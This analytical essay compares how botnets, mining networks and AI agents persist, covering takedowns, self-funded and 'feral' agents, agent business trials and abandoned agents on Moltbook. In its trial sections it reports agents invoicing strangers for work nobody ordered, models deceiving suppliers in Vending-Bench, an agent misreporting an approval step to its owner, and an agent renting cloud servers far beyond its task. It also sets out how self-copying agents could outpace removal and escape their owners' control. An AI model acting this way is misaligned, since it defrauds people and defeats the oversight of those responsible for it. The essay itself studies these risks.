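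In a later trial in the Netherlands, Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues (2021, *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*) asked 95 customers by phone what they had done. Of the 50 who had received a notice, 43 were clean, compared with 23 of the 45 who had not. Nearly all of the notified owners had taken at least one of the five recommended steps, but only 24% had taken all five. Signs of competing malware on the home network cut the chance of a successful clean-up by 54%, so even a cooperative owner could fail because of a second infection.

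Most of those notices came with quarantine. Only 11 of the people surveyed had received just an email, and nine of them said they had acted on it. Eleven is too few to judge whether email works, but the result is a little more encouraging than the earlier trial and is a reason not to dismiss warnings altogether.

Quarantine could in principle end an infection like Mirai. It cut the median duration of an infection from 66 hours to 26. If it reached every infected device and shortened the average infection by the same proportion, each copy would have about 40% as much time to spread. In the epidemic model, an R₀ of 2 would fall to 0.8 and the infection would die out. But the provider relied on outside reports of infections, which on a typical day covered only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers could see. If quarantine reached one infection in ten, the average infection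 would shorten by only about 6% and R₀ would fall from 2 to about 1.9.

The provider did better than that calculation suggests. Infections among its home customers fell from about 150 a day to fewer than 80 by the end of the experiment, while Mirai overall stayed roughly constant. Longer-lasting infections have more chances to appear in a report, so the quarantine may have caught the most persistent ones.

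Few providers have much reason to quarantine infected customers. Quarantined customers contact the help desk, and this provider's quarantine system sometimes ran out of room. The provider didn't quarantine business customers. Although they received no notice, 58% of infected business customers were clean after two weeks, and their median infection lasted 198 hours. Still, quarantine had a clear effect in a randomised trial, whereas the national anti-botnet centres had made no detectable difference to the Conficker worm.

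### Deleting copies without asking

Police can sometimes remove an infection without involving the owner, but they need a way to send commands to the copies and legal permission to change other people's computers.

Emotet was a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. US authorities counted more than 1.6 million infected machines between April 2020 and January 2021. That January, police from several countries seized its servers and used them to send an update to the infected machines. The update cut the machines off from the operators and made the malware uninstall itself on 25 April. US officials pointed out that foreign officers, not the FBI, had placed the update on a server overseas. Police had a clear right to seize servers in their own countries, but their authority to alter private computers elsewhere was less clear.

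A computer that stayed offline from January to April would have missed the update. The uninstaller also left behind any other malware that Emotet had installed. Emotet returned in November 2021, when its operators used another botnet, TrickBot, to install new copies on machines that TrickBot had already infected.

The FBI got a court's permission before removing PlugX, a program that hackers backed by China had used to control Windows computers, many of them in people's homes. A court in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. The FBI worked with the French authorities and the security company Sekoia, according to The Record, a security news site, and sent the copies a command to delete themselves. The US Department of Justice says the FBI tested the command beforehand to make sure it wouldn't affect legitimate programs or collect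 anyone's files. The operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks, and the FBI arranged for internet providers to tell the owners.

It is hard to say how many US machines the operation missed. Vumetric's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) cites an FBI count of at least 45,000 US internet addresses that had contacted the PlugX server since September 2023. The FBI cleaned fewer than one computer for every ten of those addresses, but it may have cleaned a larger share of the infected computers, because one computer can use many addresses over 16 months and some owners will have replaced their machines before the first warrant. Any computer that stayed switched off throughout the warrant period would have kept its copy of PlugX, and the warrants didn't cover computers in other countries.

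US authorities have continued to use court orders in this way. In January 2024 they neutralised a network of hundreds of home and small-office routers controlled by Russian military intelligence, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet*.

In November 2026 the authorities acted against Gootloader, malware that criminals used to break into computers and sell the access to ransomware gangs. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports that the operation removed the malware from more than 100 servers, including hijacked websites, and seized the web addresses used to deliver and control it. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, but we can't infer from that eight-year total how many were still infected in November. For those computers, the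 authorities relied on the older method of having Shadowserver and internet providers find and notify the owners.

Defenders cut the peer-to-peer botnet Sality off from its operator without removing the malware from infected machines. Each machine kept a list of well-connected machines that passed orders along. The security company CrowdStrike fed false entries into these lists until the machines lost contact with one another and with the operator. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) reports that this isolated more than 15,000 infected computers. They can no longer receive orders or download new malware, but they stay infected until their owners clean them. Sality began as a virus that spread when people copied infected files, so some copies may keep spreading without the operator.

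### Why the two kinds respond differently

| Action | What it changed | Effect | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum's Merge | Reward | Mining on the main network stopped the same day | 12% of the computing power on other currencies after five months |
| China's mining ban | Legal risk in one country | Global computing power fell by about half | Full recovery by the end of the year, with some mining in secret |
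| Tornado Cash sanctions | Legal risk for users and builders | 72% fewer transactions a week | Working contracts, with most pools refilled |
| Emails about Mirai | Owner's knowledge | None that the trial could detect | 23% still infected after two weeks |
| Quarantine for Mirai | Owner's knowledge and internet access | 92% clean after two weeks | 8% still infected, plus every case that nobody reported |
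| PlugX removal | The copies | About 4,258 computers and networks cleaned | An unknown number of copies |
| Emotet takedown | The copies and the operators' servers | Botnet offline | Operators free to rebuild, which took ten months |
| Sality disruption | The operator's control | More than 15,000 machines isolated | The same machines, still infected |

Miners and builders pay attention to the system they run. They noticed changes in the reward or the law within hours or weeks, and many had the money and skill to get around them by moving machines abroad, switching currencies or hiding their addresses. The owner of a camera infected with Mirai pays no attention to the malware, so a change in its profits or legal status wouldn't affect what the owner does. But the owner also won't hide the camera from the police or move it abroad. When the FBI sent copies of PlugX a command to delete themselves,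 no owner tried to stop it.

Willing participants come back only if they can still earn a reward. When China banned mining, miners there could move because Bitcoin paid the same reward everywhere, and their departure even increased it for a while. Ethereum's miners were just as willing and had more adaptable equipment, but when Ethereum stopped paying them, most quit because no other currency could pay so many miners. A ban affects only the people a government can find and punish, while removing the reward at its source affects participants in every country at once, including those in hiding.

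Neglectful owners do respond to some incentives, and quarantine is one. When Rodríguez and colleagues asked 37 quarantined customers why they had followed the advice, 19 said they wanted their internet connection back, and another nine gave that as one of their reasons. Only 11 of all the notified customers mentioned any concern for other people. These owners cared about their internet connection even though they had no interest in Mirai. An incentive can therefore work against neglect if it affects something the owner values and the owner is sure to notice.

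Although the owners don't resist, the software may have defences of its own. The Conficker worm, for example, blocked access to security companies' websites. An infection that renews itself can also recover after being deleted, as Mozi appears to have done after its kill switch was triggered.

Botnets depend on neglect, but they often return after a takedown because their operators are willing participants. Like the Chinese miners, the operators adapt and return because there is still a profit to be made. Emotet's operators came back after police had seized their servers and deleted copies of the malware, because they were still free and other people's computers were still easy to infect. AISURU's operators returned within weeks of being exposed.

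Even a small profit may be enough to keep someone running the software. CrowdStrike estimated that Sality's operator had stolen at least $150,000 in digital currency over about eight years, mostly by replacing the payment address a victim had copied with the operator's own. That is less than $20,000 a year, though the operator may have had other income. It could support one person with very low costs, and making such a business unprofitable would be hard without making theft much harder. An arrest would work better, but the authorities haven't announced one or publicly identified the operator.

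Defenders therefore have to cut off the operator before they clean the infected machines. Otherwise, the operator can infect the machines again or send the remaining copies an update that blocks the next attempt. Defenders still have to clean the machines afterwards, because someone else could take over the thousands that remain vulnerable. In Sality's case, they isolated the machines first and are now trying to reach the owners, who need to clean them before the operator regains control or a rival takes over.

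## Agents that pay their own way

Emotet and AISURU needed their operators to bring them back. A *self-funded agent*, an AI agent that pays for its computing with money it earns or holds, might keep running without an operator. It would only need a server company, or a stranger renting out spare computing power, to keep accepting its payments.

### What an agent needs to be independent

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-sovereign if it can keep itself running without continuing human involvement. They describe four levels of progress toward self-sovereignty.

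| Level | What the agent can do | What would still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out long tasks with its principal's money and accounts | The principal ends the process or revokes its credentials |
| 2 | Holds money, buys services and covers its own costs | The host shuts down its server or account, whatever the agent's balance |
| 3 | Starts copies of itself on other hosts | Defenders remove copies faster than the agents start them |
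| 4 | Also revises its own methods and code as conditions change | The same, although the agents may adapt to each countermeasure |

An agent reaches the second level when, over a period such as a week,

expected revenue ≥ AI model + outside tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Each item on the right is a cost. Failed attempts count because the agent pays to run the model whether or not a task succeeds. Unlike a miner, who can look up what a guess is worth, an agent has to find someone willing to pay for its work.

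Breaking even on average isn't enough to survive, because income goes up and down. An agent that exactly breaks even will sooner or later have a losing streak long enough to empty its wallet. If it makes an average surplus of *m* a day, *v* is the standard deviation of its daily result and *W* is its reserve, the chance that it ever runs out of money is approximately

e^(−2*mW* ÷ *v*²)

Suppose an agent makes on average $1 a day more than it spends, with a standard deviation of $20. With $300 in reserve, it has a 22% chance of eventually going bankrupt, and with $600 the chance is 5%. These figures assume that one bad day doesn't make the next more likely. A ban from the site where the agent sells its work would break that assumption.

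At the third level, income also limits how fast an agent can replace the copies that defenders remove, because each new copy costs money. If starting a copy costs *K*, an agent with a surplus of *m* a day can afford one every *K* ÷ *m* days, and the population grows only if the average copy lasts longer than that. For example, if a new copy costs $100 and copies last 20 days on average, each one needs a surplus of more than $5 a day for the population to grow. If defenders shorten the average life to 10 days, each needs more than $10 a day, so agents that comfortably cover their running costs can still die out.

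Qu and colleagues also consider who would keep the money. Each copy could have its own wallet, all the copies could share one with the developer, or each could pay the developer a share of its surplus. They expect the arrangements that pay developers to appear first. With a shared wallet, the developer could also stop the copies by emptying it.

### Agents that outlive their principals

Hu and Fangting call an agent *feralized* once its principal has died, lost the cryptographic keys that control it or, in the case of an online organisation, lost the interest of its members. The term comes from domestic animals whose descendants live wild. The agent's payments still go through, so nothing on the blockchain shows the change, but nobody is checking on the agent any more. Its AI model may be replaced, its memories accumulate, and only the habits that bring in money last.

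Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 20 February 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. If the owner dies and the heir doesn't claim the agent, the community votes on a new owner.

They then looked for ways to defeat their own rule. A thief could register a false death and take over a living person's agent. Someone who stood to inherit a valuable agent would have a reason to kill its owner. An agent could invent a human owner and in effect inherit itself. Each repair required a stronger check that the owner was a real person, and the agents might learn to pass that check too. The exercise helps find weaknesses in an ownership rule, but it isn't evidence that feral agents exist.

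Their idea that such an agent only goes bankrupt, and that anyone's payment can revive it, also overlooks that the AI model runs on ordinary computers. A blockchain can preserve the agent's wallet for decades, but someone would still have to be storing its files and selling access to a model that could use them.

An agent could also pay its costs from an endowment. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, another speculative design, Hu and Long (2026) imagine people leaving money to agents that carry out their wishes after they die. Each agent would spend no more than the return on its endowment, so it would need no customers. At a 4% return, an agent that cost $30 a day would need about $274,000. Anyone could add to the fund. One participant in the project imagined grandchildren paying for the agent's computing by sending digital currency as an offering to their ancestor. So far, the participants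 have only drafted and simulated these wills.

### What happened in Spore.fun

Hu and Fangting cite the Spore.fun experiment as proof that their starting point already exists. Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched Spore.fun in December 2024. Each agent issued its own *meme coin*, a digital currency whose value depends mostly on attention, and used the proceeds to pay for computing. The agents ran in a sealed part of the processor that even the machine's owner could not inspect. If an agent's coin reached a total value of $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the coin fell short by a deadline, such as 14 days, the agent had to shut itself down.

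For *Spore in the Wild* (2025), Hu and Rong followed the experiment for four months, collecting 17,214 of the original agent's social media posts, tracing the agents' transactions and interviewing two of the developers. The original agent had two offspring, which had six between them. Those six had four, and those four had one. The average number of offspring per agent therefore fell from three in the second generation to two-thirds in the third and a quarter in the fourth. By 18 May 2025 all 13 descendants had stopped running and only the original remained, with about $114,000 in its wallet. At $30 a day, that would pay for more than ten years of computing if the money kept its value.

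Much of what happened to the agents depended on people outside the experiment. Traders known as snipers bought up new coins the moment they appeared, which left little for ordinary buyers and wiped out an early generation of agents. The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to protect later generations. Pranksters repeated an insult to one agent until it began using the insult too. The agents also needed accounts on the social network X to attract buyers, and X could suspend those accounts.

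Hu and Fangting describe infrastructure for which nobody has a kill switch. Spore.fun's developers had one, which Hu and Rong report could end any agent. The experiment showed that software can hold money, pay for its own computing and reproduce under rules that people wrote. But its principals were present throughout and had to step in to keep it going, so it didn't test what a feral agent would do. Its income came from speculators who hoped a coin would rise, a less dependable source than customers who need a service.

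### Is this a third kind of persistence?

A feral agent is neglected by its principal, who is dead or has forgotten it and gets nothing from it, but not by a company that rents it a server. The company can delete the copy on that server, and keeps it running because it receives rent. If the agent's money runs out, the company will give the space to another customer, so the company is a willing participant by the withdrawal test.

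The informing test is harder to apply. The company knows that a customer's program is running, but it may not know that the customer is an AI agent with no owner. Some companies would probably close the account if they found out, out of disapproval or fear of legal trouble. Others would treat the agent like any other customer who pays on time. The agent's own customers might think they were dealing with an ordinary small business, and the validators who process its payments would care no more about it than they do about Kimwolf's address book.

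Self-funded agents arguably belong in a separate category. Somebody decides to buy and switch on each mining machine, whereas a self-funded agent could look for its own hosts, and no host would have to want that agent in particular. If one company refused its money, the agent could go to another, so persuading hosts to refuse would work only if nearly all of them agreed. Defenders would also have no principal to warn, fine or arrest, and they could never be sure that a bankrupt agent was gone for good, because it might be revived.

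However, the cases already described have most of these features. Bitcoin pays its hosts, and Tornado Cash has no owner who could switch it off. AISURU combined neglect in one layer with willing participation in another. A feral agent would combine them too, since its principal neglects it and its suppliers are willing because they are paid.

The case against seems stronger as long as the agent rents its computers, because their owners then run it simply for money. The software would recruit its own hosts, which would be new and would affect how quickly it could replace the ones it lost. An agent that broke into computers instead of renting them would be a self-renewing infection, however much money it had.

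### Do agents break even today?

None of this matters much unless agents can pay their bills. In late 2026, Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run real businesses, tested whether they could. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists results for 15 online businesses, five for each of three AI models, and all 15 lost money. Each business started with $1,000 and ran for 77 hours from 30 November, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). The agents could advertise but could not send unsolicited messages, and they had to deliver within 24 hours. In the table, spending is revenue plus losses.

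| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Total loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $1,013 | $95 and $503 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $447 | $18 and $254 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $1,282 | $130 and $311 |
| All 15 businesses | 12 | $826 | $3,568 | $2,742 | $18 and $503 |

All 15 businesses lost money, and together they took in 23 cents for every dollar they spent. A service that produced funeral programmes earned the most, $338 from two sales, but also lost the most. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first without selling anything, because it spent the least. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that it had concluded that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data.

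Claude came closer to running a working business than its losses suggest. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, against about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, the same advertising would have brought in about $1,640, which is $70 less than the five businesses spent. This comparison assumes the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil.

But these figures leave out the cost of running the AI models, which is the first item in Qu and colleagues' condition. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial that included this cost. Seven models each received $300, a computer and a bank account, and were told to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They spent about $360 on goods and services and about $2,800 on computing, and earned nothing apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. Their advertising and emails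 brought 11 genuine visitors. At the same hourly rate, computing would have cost Andon Labs' businesses about $6,400, more than twice their recorded losses.

Most of the agents in this trial spent much of their time asleep, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Cheaper models would have reduced the bill. Qu and colleagues cite one that costs about a dollar an hour to run, compared with an average of more than $5 in this trial. But an agent with no revenue loses money even on a very cheap model.

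Two of the agents billed people a total of $12,431 for work that nobody had ordered. One of them, running on Qwen 3.8, hit a limit on outgoing email and began issuing invoices through a payment company, which delivered them to strangers. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs after complaints and cancelled the invoices. If the recipients had paid a quarter of the total, the whole trial would have roughly covered its costs. An agent that can't earn enough honestly might therefore survive by fraud, and Qu and colleagues warn that agents rewarded for income could turn to crime if it pays better.

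Having an existing product didn't help in an earlier trial by the same company. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the model spent 24 hours trying to expand a phone app that already had 61 users. The app gained five users and no revenue. The company put the loss at $447, but the agent's cash had fallen by only $99.50, so most of the loss was presumably the cost of computing.

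### The vending machines

The main evidence on the other side comes from Andon Labs' vending machines. The AI company Anthropic, which had one in its office, described a small vending business as a good early test of whether an AI can manage and acquire resources. By August 2025, seven machines were in the offices of AI and related companies. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and staff would restock the machines or help with orders for a fee, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

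In June 2026 the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson said the machine in Anthropic's office was doing so well that he didn't think humans could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He gave no profit figures. A person might also earn very little from one office vending machine, so an agent could match a person's results without earning enough to pay for its computing. The machine had run for about a year, much longer than any of the other trials, and Petersson's account suggests that agents do better in a simple business with regular customers. He said the company's shops and cafés were messier.

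Agents make good profits in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), five models each started with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and finished a simulated year with average balances between $9,235 and $15,515. The three newest models all deceived their suppliers. The simulation includes some of the difficulties of real trade, such as hostile suppliers (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). But simulated customers come to the machine, while the agents in the real trials had to find their own customers, and most agents failed to do so.

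### An agent that survives on an allowance

An agent called Sami has kept going for months and writes about paying for its own existence, but by its own account, its income covered 2% of its costs over 79 days. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, on its blog, samiopenlife, the agent reports a budget of $30 a day for computing. It had spent about $2,370 and earned $50, all from one programming job in the second week.

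Sami had tried five ways of finding readers or work, and all had failed within 40 days. One publishing site banned it after about 30 days and another suspended its account. A marketplace for agents rejected all its bids, another produced no jobs, and a fifth site limited how often it could post. The blog includes a request for donations and a notice that the agent will stop if nobody renews the budget. By the withdrawal test, Sami depends on the willing participation of whoever supplies the $30.

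### What short trials cannot show

A three-day trial is too short for a new business to build a reputation or win repeat customers, and the business has to pay for its advertising at the start. Some of Andon Labs' 15 businesses might have done better over a year. Short trials can also make an agent look better than it is. When Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a Stockholm café, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described the café's first two weeks as a success, but people may visit a new café once out of curiosity. Sami's publishing account lasted about a month before it was banned, so a 77-hour trial would have ended long before the ban.

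The trials are also small. Even if each of Andon Labs' 15 businesses had an 18% chance of making a profit, all of them would lose money about one time in 20. A much lower success rate could be enough to sustain agents that can copy themselves, because one profitable agent could pay for more like it. But the copies would compete for the same customers, much as extra miners share the same reward, so each agent in a large population would earn less than the first did alone.

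Qu and colleagues accept that agents can't reliably support themselves yet, but argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work or some of the time. Agents that do very little can also last a long time without making a profit. The most frugal of Andon Labs' businesses lost $18 in 77 hours. At that rate, its $1,000 would have lasted about six months, not counting the cost of computing.

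The agents in every trial also had support that an agent on its own would have to obtain. Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs supplied bank accounts, payment services and starting money, and GPT-6.2 Astra filed 21 requests for human help. When Bottleneck Labs' agents began billing strangers, people were watching and could stop them and cancel the invoices. Nobody has published a trial of an agent that kept earning its costs for months after its principal had gone.

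## Which kind of persistence AI agents show

Agents can't yet reliably pay for themselves, so nearly all those running today presumably depend on somebody else's money or machines. That support could come from willing participation or from neglect. People don't usually keep paying for something they don't want, but companies kept paying to power comatose servers, and an agent could be just as easy to forget.

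### The argument from visible costs

The case for willing participation rests on three premises:

1. An agent costs money for as long as it runs.
2. The person who pays sees the cost.
3. A person who sees the cost of an unwanted agent stops it.

If all three are true, unwanted agents don't last long, and if an agent has been running for a year, somebody probably wants it. The argument still holds if the bill comes late, because the delay only lets an unwanted agent run for a month instead of a day.

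In May 2026 a large bill did lead an operator to shut down an AI agent. The operator had given the agent full access to an account with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and asked it to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists run. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes how the agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, then repeatedly reapplied its set-up template, which duplicated the whole arrangement. The operator found out a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30, though AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that DN42's members had tried to wear the agent down with misleading text, but it kept going until the operator shut it down.

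The operator had wanted an agent and objected only to the price, so the agent hadn't been forgotten. The price was also unusually easy to notice. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job, and at that rate the agent would have taken almost 109 years to run up the same bill.

Many owners run their agents on a flat monthly subscription, so they pay the same amount whether the agent works or not. Version 2.0 of OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer, came out in August 2026. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026) reports that the new installer looks for an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription. The AI company bears the cost of any extra work and can set usage limits, but it can't easily tell whether the owner still wants the work done.

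In a company, the person who pays for agents may not know which ones are still useful. Suppose an accounts department receives a cloud bill for $100,000 a month. An agent that costs $300 a month adds 0.3% to the bill, and only someone familiar with the agent's project would know that it ended in the spring.

Agents that run a model on the owner's hardware don't produce a separate bill. A computer that draws 100 watts around the clock uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $11 a month, which is hard to spot on a household electricity bill. If the owner would have left the computer on anyway, the agent adds even less.

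When computing is stolen, one person pays and another benefits. InfoQ also describes a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude models. The agency was charged $14,000 for a single day, about a thousand times its usual monthly bill. A charge that large is hard to miss, but a thief who ran an agent on $10 of computing a day from a large company's account might go unnoticed for years. The thief would want the agent to keep running, and the company would be paying for it through neglect.

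Falling prices weaken the argument further. The price of using a model of a given ability has fallen quickly in recent years. Suppose an owner investigates any unexplained charge above $50 a month. An agent that costs $30 a day, like Sami, would cost about $900 a month, so the owner would investigate. If prices fell by 90%, it would cost $90 a month, and the owner would still investigate. If they fell by another 90%, it would cost $9, and the owner would never look into it. Attentive owners often respond to lower prices by giving their agents more work or a better model, so their bills may not fall, but a forgotten agent keeps its old tasks and costs less to run as prices fall.

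The third premise can also fail. An owner may see a charge without knowing which agent caused it, or may leave an agent running because they fear that stopping it will break something else.

Visible costs are therefore good evidence of willing participation when an agent is expensive and its owner pays by use. They are weak evidence when the agent is cheap and runs on a flat subscription, a company account or a home computer.

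### The people who run OpenClaw

OpenClaw's spread suggests that many people want their own agent. ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), a short digest of a blog post, reports that more than 390,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub starred the project, which is a way of bookmarking it. The count measures interest, and many of those users may never have installed the program.

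The work people have put into OpenClaw is stronger evidence. According to 爱范儿, 933 people contributed to version 2.0, and 569 of them had never contributed before. The release included more than 16,000 sets of proposed changes, about half of all those the project had merged up to then. Many people clearly want the software to survive, although contributors may care about it much more than a typical user does.

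ClawBeat also describes people who found OpenClaw's monthly cost too high, often for tasks that a simple script could handle. The program is expensive because it calls an AI model repeatedly as it works in the background. If users left for this reason, they behaved as the visible-cost argument predicts, but the digest doesn't give the number who left.

Once someone has installed OpenClaw, it runs by default. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program stays on in the background and wakes to work through a checklist, every 30 minutes unless the owner changes the setting. An owner who loses interest has to remember to switch it off, whereas a miner gets regular reminders from electricity bills and payouts.

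### How long owners stay interested

The best measurements of how long people keep agents active come from Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, where most agents haven't lasted long. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 40 days of activity on the site, ending on 9 March 2026. Of the 53,809 agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had been silent for more than two days when the data ended.

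Two days is a short silence, so some of these agents may have posted again later, but a longer study found a similar pattern. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) combined three collections of Moltbook data that ran until mid-June. Most of the 181,946 accounts had posted a handful of times and stopped. The researchers picked out 30,076 accounts that posted on a regular schedule, as a program does when it runs on a timer. About a quarter of these were active in more than one calendar week, and only 520, or 1.7%, posted or commented at least twice in each of their first eight weeks.

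An agent that stops posting on Moltbook may still be sorting its owner's email, so these figures don't measure how many agents stopped altogether. The amount of posting also doesn't measure owners' enthusiasm, because Moltbook publishes a file of instructions that agents fetch every half-hour and follow. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the number of posts a day halved after the site redesigned this file in March, though the owners hadn't necessarily lost interest.

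A security failure in Moltbook's first week accidentally tested how much owners cared. The site went offline for about 44 hours, and when it returned on 3 February, every agent needed new login details, which its owner had to set up by hand. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) identified 629 early agents whose regular posting suggested that they ran without a person prompting them. Of these, 474 (75%) posted nothing in the final days of the two-week study. Such agents typically posted about 11 times a day, so a silence of several days is unlikely to be chance.

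The new login requirement reversed the informing test, because owners had to act to keep an agent, not to stop it. An owner who wouldn't do either doesn't care much about the agent, and it will run for as long as running is the default. Li's result suggests that many early agents had owners like this, who left them on until keeping them took a few minutes of effort.

The disappearances have other possible explanations. The security failure had exposed Moltbook's database, which gave careful owners a good reason to stay away, and some owners may have finished a short experiment before the site went down. Li's first observation period also seems to have included a couple of days after the restart, so some of the 474 may have logged in again and stopped later. The paper is inconsistent about whether the return was led by people who prompted their agents by hand or by the automated agents, but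 this doesn't affect the count of agents that disappeared.

Owners whose agents did last seem to be paying attention. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 of them in August 2026 and let them choose two reasons for keeping their agent on Moltbook. Experimenting, learning or research was chosen by 28 owners, and interacting or taking part in a community by 22. About two-thirds had changed the agent's set-up at least once a week during the month in question. These owners participate willingly and without pay, much like people who seed files because they enjoy it.

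But the survey probably missed the neglectful owners, because an owner who had forgotten an agent would be unlikely to answer a message about it. The researchers invited 285 people whose agents wrote unusually distinctive posts, and fewer than one in five gave a usable response.

Asking the agent isn't a good way to fill this gap. One of the 11 owners Lai and colleagues interviewed reported that his agent said it couldn't post replies without his approval, but he told the researchers he had never set up an approval step. The agent was posting and replying automatically every three hours.

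### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some people have wanted a particular AI model to keep running, regardless of which agent or app used it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, many because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The company withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026 despite another campaign, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

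The users wanted GPT-4o to survive, but they didn't host it. OpenAI ran the model on computers it controlled and hadn't published the files others would need to run it. The users' campaign worked in August because OpenAI wanted to avoid losing subscribers, but by February that reason was apparently too weak to save the model. If OpenAI had released the files, these users could have become the willing participants who kept it running.

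Retiring a model can also end agents that nobody remembers. An agent's settings usually name the model it calls. When the company stops offering that model, the agent's requests fail unless the company redirects them to a newer one or somebody changes the settings. An attentive owner can update the settings in a few minutes, but a neglected agent stops working. Its process may still start up and send requests that fail, much as the Coinhive scripts kept trying to reach dead servers.

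### The argument from limited attention

AI agents may persist through neglect because one person can start many more agents than they can watch. When a project ends or an employee leaves, an agent on a timer keeps running until somebody stops it or something it depends on disappears. If organisations start agents faster than they review them, the number without an attentive owner should grow.

Moltbook's early figures support this less strongly than they appear to. Li, citing an investigation by the security company Wiz, reports that when the site's database became public, it listed about 1.5 million agents and roughly 17,000 human accounts, or 88 agents for each person. Checking 88 agents for two minutes each would take almost three hours a day. But there was no limit on how fast people could register agents, and most of the registrations probably never became working agents. In *Collective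 Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted about 185,000 active agents over a much longer period.

A lack of supervision also isn't enough to establish neglect, since people use agents partly to avoid having to watch them. An owner who hasn't looked at an agent for three months but relies on its weekly report is a willing participant. If nobody has read the report since the manager who asked for it left, the agent is neglected. The two agents would look the same from outside, so an investigator would have to apply the informing test to the people who receive the reports.

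Lai and colleagues found a possible sign of missing owners while recruiting people for their survey. Everyone who registers an agent on Moltbook has to link it to an X account. The researchers looked up the accounts behind 1,494 agents that had been active for at least four weeks. For 213 agents (14%), the X account no longer existed under that name. Some of these owners may have abandoned both the account and the agent, but others had probably just changed their username, and X had suspended some accounts. The 14% is therefore better read as an upper limit on this kind of abandonment than as an estimate. It doesn't include owners who still use X but have forgotten their agent.

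Companies may have more neglected agents than hobbyists do, because the person who starts an agent at work doesn't pay for it and may later change jobs. Cross warns that agents can keep running after their project ends, with nobody monitoring what they cost. The article cites an April 2026 report from the Cloud Security Alliance, which found that most companies using AI agents had at least one incident involving them in the previous year. The alliance is an industry body whose members include sellers of security products, so it has some interest in drawing attention to such problems. An incident can also easily involve an agent that has an owner, such as the DN42 agent, whose operator was paying the bill.

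A figure for ownerless agents would need a careful definition, because an agent can have an owner whom the company hasn't recorded. If a security team finds 100 agents missing from its register, 90 may belong to colleagues who use them every day. Companies that sell software for tracking agents have a commercial reason to report all 100 as ownerless. The experience with comatose servers suggests that some agents do lack owners. But colleagues have more chances to notice an agent than an idle server, because an agent sends messages and changes files.

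### Exposed model servers

Some agents use models that run on the owner's computer. Ollama, a free program, makes this easy. By default, it accepts requests only from the same computer, but changing one setting opens the model to anyone on the internet.

In January 2026, SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, published a count of these open servers made with the internet-scanning company Censys. *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries over 293 days. Both companies sell security services and so benefit from public concern about the problem, but a scan at least measures the servers directly, unlike a survey of managers' impressions.

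Most of the servers came and went. The researchers saw 36% of them only once. About 23,000 servers, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. Servers in this group were seen roughly 240 times each on average, or about once every 29 hours. Home internet connections can change address, as they did in the Conficker counts, so one computer may have appeared as several short-lived servers. The true population was probably smaller and steadier than it appeared.

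These servers could support agents, but most aren't agents themselves. A model server answers the requests it receives. About 48% of the servers advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code or call other software. An agent needs such tools in order to act, but another program still has to give the model a goal and keep sending it requests.

An open server isn't necessarily a neglected one either. Its owner may use the model every day without realising that strangers can use it too. If told, this owner would close the connection to the internet and keep the model, so only the exposure is due to neglect, while the server itself runs through willing participation. SentinelLABS found about 5,000 capable servers that were available 87% of the time on average, and suggests that they were of continuing value to their operators. They might equally include machines that somebody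 set up for a trial and never turned off, which a scan can't distinguish from machines in use.

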